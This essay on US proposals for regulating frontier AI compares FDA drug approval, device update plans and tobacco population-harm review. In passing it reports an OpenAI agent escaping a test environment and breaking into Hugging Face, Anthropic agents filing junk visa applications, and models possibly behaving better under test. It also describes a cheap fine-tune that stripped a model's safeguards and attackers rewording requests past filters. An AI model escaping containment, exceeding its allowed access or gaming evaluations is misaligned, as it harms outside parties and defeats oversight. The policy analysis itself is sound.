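# Which regulator should review frontier AI systems, and whether product-safety frameworks fit them

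## The question, and what product-safety review means

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with the software that surrounds them. Governments are deciding whether a public body should review these systems before release, after release or not at all, and which body should do it. Many proposals borrow from product-safety law, under which a regulator judges an identifiable product, such as a medicine or a toy, by the harm it may do in expected use, mainly to its user. Product-safety agencies have long experience with testing, warnings and recalls, but it is much less clear that they can judge harm to whole populations or the environment, or harm that appears years later.

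American politicians put forward at least five reviewers in 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals for a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. Rep. Josh Gottheimer would give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA), according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Rep. Ted Lieu wants the Homeland Security Department to have the power to shut systems down, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. The bill described in KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* would have the Energy Department do the testing. The White House considered a watchdog modeled on the body that the American brokerage industry funds to police itself, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,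 2026). Jay Clayton, President Trump's AI czar, holds that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can address the harms, for reasons given in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The choice of agency largely determines which harms a review will consider. The NSA's staff know cyberattacks and the Energy Department's scientists know nuclear weapons, but neither group has much reason to consider job losses or gradual changes in what people believe.

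### How product-safety review works

A regulator reviewing an infant car seat can identify exactly what to judge. The seat has a design, a model number and a production line that makes near-identical copies, so crash-testing a few shows how the rest are likely to perform. Because the seat has one purpose, it is clear what to test and what counts as a pass. When a seat fails, the victim is usually the child in it, and the parents know what happened and whom to blame. The maker still controls the design and can change the buckle, write to the owners and take back faulty seats, so a mistake in testing can be corrected later.

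The law can require review before a product is sold or allow action after it causes harm. The strictest form of review is approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and may not release it until a regulator has judged the results. In lighter forms, the maker checks its own product against a published standard. After harm, a court can award damages, or an agency can impose a fine or order a recall.

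Before sale, the regulator has only predictions. After harm there are facts, but the law then requires a victim who knows about the injury, a cause that someone can trace, a defendant able to pay, and damage that money or a recall can repair. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, thinks these conditions are often missing with AI. AI harms tend to be systemic, plaintiffs will struggle to prove causation, and some of the damage consists of risks that have not yet materialized. Those are arguments for risk regulation, in which an expert agency tries to reduce harm to the public as a whole instead of compensating people one at a time. But Kaminski also criticizes risk regulation because it assumes that society will adopt the technology and fix it at the edges, and because it is poorly suited to harms that are hard to measure, such as those to dignity. She also thinks a well-designed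 regime can include liability and precaution, so regulators need not choose between acting before sale and acting after harm.

Clayton's position amounts to acting after harm occurs. In CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, he names the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, as the enforcers. Gottheimer wants review before release. Lieu's shutdown power falls between the two, since an official could use it on a released system while the damage was still spreading.

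Unlike a car seat, an AI model can cause harm outside the company that makes it before it goes on sale. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) escaped a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lau and colleagues report that one of the two models behind the agent was an internal prototype. OpenAI had not put it on sale, so a review at the point of sale would have come too late. One of the Commerce Department proposals would move testing earlier, before a company uses a model internally. That would not fully solve the problem, because the break-in happened during an evaluation.

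### Three kinds of harm

Population-level risk is harm that appears only when someone adds up many people's exposure, or that falls on people who do not use the product. Suppose an update makes a chatbot slightly more flattering, and this causes serious harm to one user in 100,000. Among a billion users, that is 10,000 people. A trial with 10,000 participants would have about a 90% chance of finding no cases. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000, testers would need roughly 300,000 participants without a single case.

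That is the easy case, because someone can count the injuries. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Kolt worries that systems that talk to millions of people could subtly shift their values or the outcome of an election. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, and the harm would be hard to measure because it might not leave any single user noticeably worse off. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives a more everyday example. When a hiring tool rejects an applicant outright, the harm is visible, but a tool that ranks certain applicants a little lower every time does comparable damage that hardly anyone sees. This damage also falls on the applicants, while the tool's user is the employer.

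Environmental risk is harm that reaches people through surroundings they share. Some of it is environmental in the literal sense, because data centres need electricity and water, and their neighbours may pay higher bills as a result. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports an interview in which Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force, urged companies to deal with both demands. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the midterm elections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm treats data centres and the safety of frontier models as separate legislative subjects. That seems right, because data-centre rules apply to a building, much of the evidence is meter readings, and the building can draw the same power whether the model inside it is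 harmless or dangerous.

The term extends to shared networks and shared information. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that went wrong. The State Department was not Anthropic's customer either when Anthropic's agents, during testing between May and August 2026, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's website, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes. The applications were only a nuisance, but the people who had to deal with them had not bought or agreed to anything.

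The environmental harm data centres cause is easy to confuse with the comparison between AI harms and pollution, but the two support different conclusions. Kaminski compares AI harms to environmental ones because both are spread out, hard to trace and hard to measure, and the people they injure have trouble acting together. That would still be true if data centres used no water. A rule that made every data centre pay for its own power would do nothing about an AI agent running out of control on someone else's servers.

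Persistent risk is harm that continues after a product has left the market, because nobody can recall what was released or because it keeps spreading. The clearest AI example is a model with open weights, whose numerical parameters the developer has published for anyone to copy, run and change. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, notes that Llama 2, a leading open model from Meta in 2023, was a file of about 140 gigabytes, small enough to fit on many phones and to download over a home connection in a little over an hour. The paper also describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which researchers spent about $200 on fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model answered questions it had previously refused about recreating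 the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel, Tokson and Lin concede that a recipe is not the hard part of building a biological weapon, so the experiment is weak evidence about pandemics. It is still good evidence that a recall would not work, because Meta could have withdrawn the model without affecting the copies people already had.

### Weapons, consumer goods, medicines, pollution

People who want to regulate AI have mostly compared it to something already regulated. Ellen Goodman groups these comparisons under nuclear weapons, consumer products, pharmaceuticals and environmental pollution, in an essay summarised by RIIPL, an information-law institute at Rutgers University.

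Nuclear weapons were an early comparison. Officials trying to make sense of generative AI wanted a precedent that combined great promise with mass destruction, and nuclear weapons were the obvious one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Within months, leading researchers had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Clayton sometimes compares AI to a consumer product ("If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of systems that hack websites) and sometimes to aviation, where in his telling the government promoted the industry and its safety together. People who want testing and a licence before release use medicines as their model. Comparisons to pollution have recently become more common. They include asbestos, long-lasting industrial chemicals and, in Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?*, plastics, which were so useful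 and widespread that removing them later became nearly impossible.

None of these comparisons is neutral. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that each implies a view about who should be in charge. Comparing AI to weapons suggests arms control and a small circle of experts with security clearances, while comparing it to electricity suggests building infrastructure and otherwise interfering little. The essay favours environmental health regulation, which has long dealt with disputes over small doses and uncertain effects, but acknowledges that this comparison also has limits. A minor change to a model can alter how safe it is, and restricting a system that produces text raises questions of free expression that restricting a solvent does not.

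Goodman concludes that the law will have to borrow from several precedents without committing to one. That is sensible but gives a legislator little guidance. Carpenter (2024), a political scientist who studies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), more usefully objects that talk of an "FDA for AI" has relied on vague metaphors, when the important questions are how the institution works, what political pressures its industry creates and whether that industry could capture it.

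### Why frontier models are awkward to review

Unlike the car seat, a frontier model has many uses, from drafting contracts to debugging a hospital's software. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain why this matters for testing. When a system predicts one thing, such as whether a borrower will repay, evaluators can hold back some past cases and compare the predictions with what happened, and other evaluators can reproduce the result. A general-purpose model has no such target, so evaluators have to use sets of sample questions. These often look little like the work people give the model, and the results can change with the wording of a request. Rules that cover every use then tend to rest on what is easy to measure, such as the amount of computing used in training, which is a poor guide to most harms. The objection has less force against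 a test for one dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, because the testers know what they are looking for.

A second difficulty is that product-safety principles assume a single provider controls the whole chain of production, according to AEI's *Regulating AI*, an interview with the economist Bronwyn Howell. An AI system may contain open-source parts made by others, and businesses that use the system may retrain it or connect it to tools its developer never saw. The developer also keeps changing the system, so a reviewer's findings about the March version may not apply to the May version.

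Scholars draw opposite lessons from this. Wang and Barocas want governments to regulate uses of AI and their effects, and to leave the model itself mostly alone. Arbel and colleagues want oversight of AI as a technology, beginning during research and development, because some of its risks cut across every application. Which approach fits a given harm depends on whether the harm arises from a particular use. Bias in lending does, and a banking regulator can find it, but the break-in at Hugging Face involved no customer or application for a sector regulator to inspect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* takes a third position, that any attempt to stop dangerous AI from spreading is brittle if it depends on one chokepoint, and that governments should put their effort into defences across society. That is a reason not to rely on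 a reviewer alone, but a weaker reason to have no reviewer, since better defences take time to build.

### What a review regime has to settle

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that interventions work better the more precisely policymakers can identify the harm and the party best placed to prevent it. Frontier AI systems are hard to pin down, so identifying both means answering five questions.

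1. What is the regulated unit, the thing on which the regulator passes judgement? For a medicine it is a molecule in a given use. For AI it might be a model, a company, a data centre or an application. The Energy Department bill singles out companies, by how much they have spent on AI; the NSA bill singles out models.

2. What triggers review? Sale is the traditional answer. Others are the cost of training, a measured ability, internal use, or a large enough change to an existing system. Under Trump's voluntary scheme of June 2026, three agencies must devise benchmarks that mark out a frontier model, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

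3. Who must prove what, and how convincingly? This is the evidence standard, and the default matters as much as the test. Under a 2025 Senate bill in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, a system would stay off the market until its developer had shown compliance. Under Gottheimer's bill, the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. On the June scheme, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* asks officials to publish the standard of evidence, even if the tests themselves stay classified.

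4. Whose harm counts? A reviewer may look only at users, or also at bystanders, at the public as a whole and at people some years from now. The NSA would examine help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The 2025 Senate bill also lists damage to civil liberties and labour markets, which calls for a different kind of staff.

5. What can the regulator do after release? It may be able to collect reports of harm, demand changes, impose fines or order a shutdown. Lieu's bill provides for penalties of up to $20 million a day against a company that defies an emergency order. That is a serious threat to a firm running a model on its own machines, and no help at all with a copy on a stranger's laptop.

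## Drug approval at the FDA as a model for AI

For a new medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has established answers to all five questions. It regulates a molecule with a stated use. Its review begins before the first volunteer takes the drug, the company bears the burden of proof, the agency mainly considers harm to patients, and it can later take the drug off the market. The FDA also makes some judgements about whole populations, as with tobacco and opioids, but people who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean ordinary drug approval.

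### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to the FDA for permission to begin human trials, submitting its toxicity results, manufacturing details and trial plans. A review team that includes a doctor, a statistician and a pharmacologist has 30 days to respond. It can impose a "clinical hold" if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, or if the application lacks enough information to judge the risk. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. More often the agency suggests improvements and the trial goes ahead.

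The trials come in three phases, each larger than the last.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers look for | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | A tolerable dose, immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, less common side effects | About 25–30% |

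Multiplying the last column together, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

The company then submits everything it has, including any studies that went badly. The agency takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review and, according to the FDA's *Step 4*, another 6 to 10 months to reach a decision. Each specialist reviews one part of the file. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or missing data, and others check the factory. An outside committee may advise on difficult cases. The FDA uses "safe" to mean only that a drug's benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. If the reviewers are not satisfied, they send a letter listing the problems, and the company can run more studies, ask for a hearing or give up.

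The law also requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The FDA's default used to be two convincing trials. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that one trial plus confirming evidence would normally be enough. Draft guidance followed in June, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that it leaves the legal standard unchanged. The confirming evidence can come from similar drugs or from knowledge of how the disease works. Under the draft, the strictness of the statistics also depends on how likely it was, before the trial, that the drug would work. So the FDA can accept fewer trials partly because pharmacologists already know a lot about drugs. An AI regulator would have much less background knowledge to rely on.

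After approving a drug, the FDA can require further studies, collect reports of side effects, change the label or withdraw the drug. For some serious illnesses, it grants accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that probably predicts whether patients will benefit, such as the level of HIV in the blood. If later studies do not confirm the benefit, the agency can withdraw the approval.

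Follow-up after approval is the weakest part of the FDA's system. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had met only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A likely reason is that once a drug is on sale, the company is earning money from it and the FDA can no longer threaten to withhold approval, which was its strongest threat. This is a bad sign for AI, because much of the important evidence about AI systems will appear only after release.

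### Why the tests need the veto

Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. Because the agency needs particular results to decide, it can specify how companies must run their tests and check that they did so. Companies also test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they would need to convince themselves. Most of the system's cost comes from these experiments, and the agency's own decision costs little by comparison.

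Patents give drug companies another good reason not to mislead the regulator. A company makes most of its profit from its newest products, which are still under patent, so even a successful one will soon need approval again. This incentive should carry over well to AI, since the leading developers also depend on a stream of new models.

Developers have less incentive to test thoroughly when the regulator cannot block a release. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of some powerful models to report test results but did not make release depend on them, and the White House's 2026 testing scheme is voluntary. Under rules like these, a developer that tests more thoroughly mostly ends up with more unfavorable results to report.

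### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Drug approval works when the regulator can identify the product and the company behind it, measure the main risks, see whether testing and development are taking place, and stop anyone who tries to get around the rules. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether each condition holds for frontier AI, and stress that the answers could change as the industry and the science develop.

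Drug approval is hard to apply to AI models partly because the models keep changing after release. Every pill of a given drug contains the same molecule, so researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. Nobody has settled how large a change makes an AI model a new product, and without an answer, a regulator cannot tell whether an incident involving one version is evidence about the next. An unreleased model is also more dangerous than a failed drug sitting on a shelf, because a thief can copy it. Approval might therefore have to begin before training, or at least before a company uses the model internally.

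The companies are easier to identify because training a leading model is so expensive that only a few firms can do it. Some have already set up teams to document catastrophic risks. Cheaper training methods would make the companies harder to identify. The businesses that deploy a model often did not train it, and may lack the expertise or access to test it properly. Licensed doctors and pharmacists stand between a medicine's maker and the patient, but AI has no equivalent profession.

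Measuring the risks is harder still. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they have established tests for it and data on how often it happens. Some dangers of AI are easy to name, but nobody can estimate their probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Developers use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. The main weakness of both is that testers tend to examine scenarios they have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use, a problem that drug reviewers do not face.

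A drug trial is difficult to hide because it needs patients, hospitals and ethics boards. An AI developer, by contrast, can run a test on its own computers, dislike the result and run a different one without any outsider knowing. A regulator could reduce this problem by putting its own staff inside the companies, as happens with banks, but that takes a lot of people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Developing a model is easier to detect than testing it, because large training runs use so much computing power that the companies supplying it can notice. That will help only as long as dangerous models require such large runs.

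Health insurers help enforce FDA drug approval. They generally will not pay for an unapproved drug, which makes it hard to build a large business selling one. Nothing similar stops people from using an unapproved AI model, and a laboratory in another country can offer one over the internet. International agreement on minimum rules therefore matters more for AI than for drugs.

Carpenter and Ezell consider two obstacles the most serious. The first is enforcing rigorous testing and restrictions on development and release. The second, which they think may be more important, is that drug approval relies on large samples and well-defined risks, while AI evaluators have no established indicators of catastrophe. The second looks harder to fix because Congress cannot create a reliable test by passing a law, though it could give a regulator more inspectors and the right to enter laboratories.

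Advocates of FDA-style approval for AI reply that the FDA did not start with its present powers either. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market but gave it no general power to block them before sale. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI approval, describes how the FDA's powers grew. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze, after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety, although the FDA had only 60 days to block a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Methods for running trials developed over the same decades.

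This history shows that a lack of institutions is not a permanent objection to approval regulation, but it is less reassuring about what happens before those institutions exist. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, and they recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the medicine because it was in physical containers shipped to known places. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning is a poor strategy if society cannot easily recover from the first disaster.

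### What a clean trial can rule out

The difficulty with catastrophic risk is partly mathematical. If each patient independently has a probability *p* of suffering a certain side effect, the chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

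If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the true risk were higher, a trial of that size would show at least one case more than 95% of the time. The result is still consistent with up to 10,000 cases if 10 million people later take the drug.

Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. It also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 300 of the 3,000 patients were elderly, the trial would rule out only risks above 1 in 100 for elderly people. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a report of no events means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. The rule works only when the trial records no cases of the harm. If a harm such as depression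 is already common in the population, researchers have to compare people who take the drug with people who don't, and may need far more people to detect a small increase.

AI testers can run a test a million times at little cost, which is a big advantage. If none of a million realistic requests for medical advice produced a dangerous answer, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers would be 3 in a million. That is valuable evidence about ordinary use. At a billion requests a day, that rate would mean up to 3,000 dangerous answers daily, but a regulator could weigh that number against the benefits, much as it does for a drug.

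The calculation fails when someone is trying to cause harm. It is valid only if the test cases are a fair sample of later use, and an attacker does not choose requests at random. Attackers try different wordings until one gets past the safeguards, and can then reuse it or share it. A million ordinary requests without a failure are almost no evidence of how a system will handle a request designed to cause one. Drug trials do not face this problem with liver disease, which does not adapt to gaps in the testing.

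Rare catastrophes raise a different problem, because there are too few independent cases to count. Suppose companies had released 60 frontier models and none had caused a catastrophe. Even if all 60 were comparable, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the risk at about 5% per release, which is too high to be reassuring. The next model would also be more capable than the earlier ones, so it would not really be comparable to them. Testing the same model many times does not help much, because every run could share the same hidden flaw.

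A regulator can measure precursors to an AI-assisted pandemic, such as whether a model helps an untrained person do laboratory work, but it cannot establish the probability of such a pandemic by running trials and waiting to see whether one occurs.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on tasks that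 resemble the steps needed to make a virus. The materials were safe, and the people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

This result does not show that AI was useless. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says that with only nine successes in total, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the actual rates were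 so much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results favoured AI slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, and tended to get further through the steps of each task. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most plausibly gave a small benefit, but it may have given none.

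Before the trial, AI models had been outscoring human experts on written biology tests. In drug approval, such scores would be called surrogate endpoints, which the FDA accepts only when there are scientific reasons to think they predict what happens to patients. The trial suggests that the written tests were a poor guide to what beginners could do in a laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when beginners worked only on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. A regulator that had seen only one of these studies would have judged the danger very differently depending on which one it was.

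Companies also released four new frontier models during the trial, according to a post by one of its authors for the evaluation group METR (2026). By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, the models that participants had started with were no longer the best available. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on a test of virology troubleshooting, about as well as teams of top human virologists.

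*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) looked more closely at what had gone wrong in the trial. On one task, the models often gave beginners the wrong plan before the practical work had started, although many people had assumed that the beginners failed because they lacked practical skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. A new trial might still not find a large effect, but the old result is a weak basis for reassurance about current models.

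Even a perfect repeat of a trial would measure something far removed from the harm that worries people. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a fivefold improvement in a future trial would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That judgement depends on many steps the trial would not test, including whether anyone would want to cause an outbreak.

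### Three versions of AI approval

The main proposals disagree about when in an AI system's life approval should come. *Safe Before Sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, applies the FDA's approach to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Under its proposals, developers would bear the burden of proof and regulators would have direct access to the evidence. There would also be checks along the whole supply chain, so a company building a medical chatbot on someone else's model could not rely solely on that model's earlier approval.

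The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the industry, was more sceptical in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It found that approval fits particular applications better than base models. A regulator can check whether a medical chatbot serves its purpose and compare its benefits with its risks, but "effective" has no clear meaning for a base model, which has no stated purpose. Approving a base model would be more like the FDA's work under the 1938 law, which required companies to provide evidence of safety but not of benefit.

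*Certified Safe* takes most of its design from how American regulators certify aircraft. A company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would need permission to begin, and would have to describe the model, its expected abilities and its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. This partly resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After the experiments, the regulator would issue a document setting out how the company could release the model and what it had to do afterwards.

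This is the most complete of the three, but it also depends most heavily on tests that do not yet exist. *Certified Safe* says the main challenges include writing a full list of requirements, inventing reliable experiments for them, and stopping companies from using a model internally without permission. It also doubts that computing power is a good way to decide which models need review. Its urgent recommendations are better evaluations, clearer conditions for release and better ways to track computing power, all of which have to come before the approval system.

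Reviewing applications would not address a danger like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no application. For that kind of danger, the regulator has to examine the base model, probably with a short list of tests for specific abilities. Presenting those tests as proof that the model is safe for every use would be misleading.

### Delay and general use

Critics of FDA-style approval argue that an AI model might be out of date before its review was finished. According to the FDA's *Drug Approval*, clinical trials take six to seven years and the agency's review another 6 to 12 months. In the meantime, people would lose the benefits of better models, and developers in less strict countries could move ahead. The biology trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, shows that the problem is real, although according to METR's post, a shortage of skilled staff is a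 bigger obstacle than money.

Supporters can reply that the length of a review depends partly on funding. Before 1992 the FDA took 21 to 29 months on average to decide on a drug, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). Congress then allowed the agency to charge companies fees, and the average is now about 10 months. Many AI tests are also much faster than clinical trials, because a computer can run them overnight. Strict rules also don't always drive an industry away. Europe once approved medicines on weaker evidence than the United States did, and Carpenter and Ezell note that it later moved toward the American standard. But AI models are easier to offer across borders than medicines, so the same may not happen with AI.

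METR's post suggests a compromise for the slow studies. Developers would keep running quick tests on each new model, while researchers ran a large trial about twice a year to check whether the quick tests were still a good guide. If a trial revealed a danger, the developer could strengthen the safeguards on models already in use. This seems more realistic than holding back every model for its own trial. However, it works only if the developer can still change the model, so it would not help with open weights. It may also be unacceptable if a few months of exposure could do enormous damage.

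The other common objection is that the FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, while people use a frontier model for almost anything. A partial reply is that doctors may also prescribe a drug for a condition that is not on its label. The system allows this because a trained professional makes the decision and can be sued for making it badly. Most chatbot users have no such professional between them and the product. So the objection holds against certifying a frontier model as generally safe, but not against requiring tests for a few named dangers.

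Some critics, many of them libertarian, would rather rely on liability or the industry's own standards. Carpenter and Ezell answer that medicine already uses both alongside approval, and that an approved drug can still lead to a lawsuit.

### Medical devices that change after approval

The FDA already regulates some AI as medical devices, such as software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke. The maker of such software will want to retrain it on new images, but a significant change to a medical device normally requires another submission to the agency. If every update required one, manufacturers would have a reason to leave outdated software in use.

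Congress addressed this in 2022 by allowing the FDA to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance issued in December 2024, the manufacturer of an AI device should use the plan to describe the changes it expects to make, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

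For the stroke software, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It would specify which scans the manufacturer must use for testing and how many strokes the updated version must find. If the update fell short, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The manufacturer also could not use the plan to turn the software into a tumour detector, because that different use would need its own review.

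Approving a plan for updates in advance answers part of the complaint that approval cannot cope with software that keeps changing. This works for a device because it has a fixed purpose and the manufacturer can predict what an update is supposed to do. A frontier developer often cannot say in advance what abilities a larger model will have, so it could not write such a plan for its next generation of models. It could write one for smaller changes, such as updating a safety filter or making a model cheaper to run. The plan could also set limits on certain abilities, such as finding ways into computer networks, and require a new review if an update exceeded them. Regulators would then need trustworthy tests only for those abilities, but they would still need them before approving the plan.

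## Tobacco and opioids: how the FDA weighs harm to a whole population

The FDA ordinarily approves a medicine based on whether it is good for the patients who take it. But under a 2009 law, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and the FDA must also consider the effects on people who have never used the product. This is probably the closest thing in American product law to a test for population-level risk. The FDA approved opioid painkillers under drug law, whose wording focuses on the patient, and much of the harm fell on other people.

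### The 2009 test

The law covers any tobacco product that was not on the American market before 15 February 2007. The FDA must refuse an application that fails to show the product meets the public-health standard, so the company bears the burden of proof. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025) explains that the agency must weigh risks and benefits to the whole population. The law requires it to consider how likely existing tobacco users are to stop and how likely non-users are to start.

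The FDA weighs how many people a tobacco product would draw away from cigarettes against how many teenagers it would attract, so it can authorize a harmful product and reject a much less harmful one.

Cigarettes already on sale in early 2007 don't have to pass this test. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) objects that vapes and nicotine pouches are far less dangerous than cigarettes, yet their makers face burdens that cigarette makers do not. An AI law that covered only future models could have the same flaw, since older models with weaker safeguards would stay in use without review.

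### Good for every switcher, bad for the population

Suppose that smoking does 100 units of harm to a person over a lifetime, and a new e-cigarette does 20. (These numbers are invented.) Ten thousand smokers switch to it completely, and 50,000 people who would otherwise have used no nicotine take it up.

| Group | People | Change in harm per person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers who switch | 10,000 | −80 | −800,000 |
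| New users | 50,000 | +20 | +1,000,000 |
| Whole population | 60,000 | | +200,000 |

The population is worse off even though every smoker who switches is much better off. A clinical trial that enrolled only smokers would correctly measure the large benefit in the first row, but it could not detect the harm in the second row, however many smokers it enrolled.

More generally, let *c* be the harm from smoking and *e* the harm from the new product. If *S* smokers switch and *N* other people start, the net benefit is *S*(*c* − *e*) − *Ne*. The product does more harm than good once *N*/*S* exceeds (*c* − *e*)/*e*. In this example, the threshold is four new users for each smoker who switches. If the e-cigarette did only 5 units of harm, the threshold would be 19, so the result depends heavily on how harmful the new product is.

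The break-even number of new users also depends on what the switchers would have done without the e-cigarette and whether new users later take up smoking. If 2,000 of the 10,000 switchers would have given up nicotine altogether, the e-cigarette has made those 2,000 worse off, and the break-even number drops from 40,000 to 30,000. If all the switchers would have kept smoking, but a tenth of the new users later move on to cigarettes, it drops from 40,000 to about 28,600.

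Real models follow the population over time. *Modeling the Potential Effects of New Tobacco Products and Policies* (Vugrin, Rostron and colleagues, 2015), a project of the FDA and Sandia National Laboratories, presents one in which people can start, quit, switch products or use two at once. Companies also have their own models. *Investigating the population health impact of an oral tobacco–derived nicotine pouch product* uses one from the tobacco company Altria, whose subsidiary makes the pouches. It projects that the pouches will prevent nearly half a million premature deaths by 2100. If adult switching stayed constant in the model, youth uptake would have to rise to about 49 times its starting level before the overall effect became harmful.

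That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a percentage increase means little without its starting level, and in the simple formula a low estimate of *e* makes almost any uptake look tolerable. The tipping point is the useful part of such a model, because a regulator can watch whether real behaviour is approaching it.

### What applicants have to prove

The FDA has generally treated flavour as the main influence on who takes up e-cigarettes. Teenagers show little interest in tobacco flavour, so a company could win approval for a tobacco-flavoured product by showing that it helped smokers switch. Fruit and dessert flavours appeal to teenagers, so the agency wanted evidence that they helped adults more than tobacco flavour did, by enough to outweigh the extra risk to young people.

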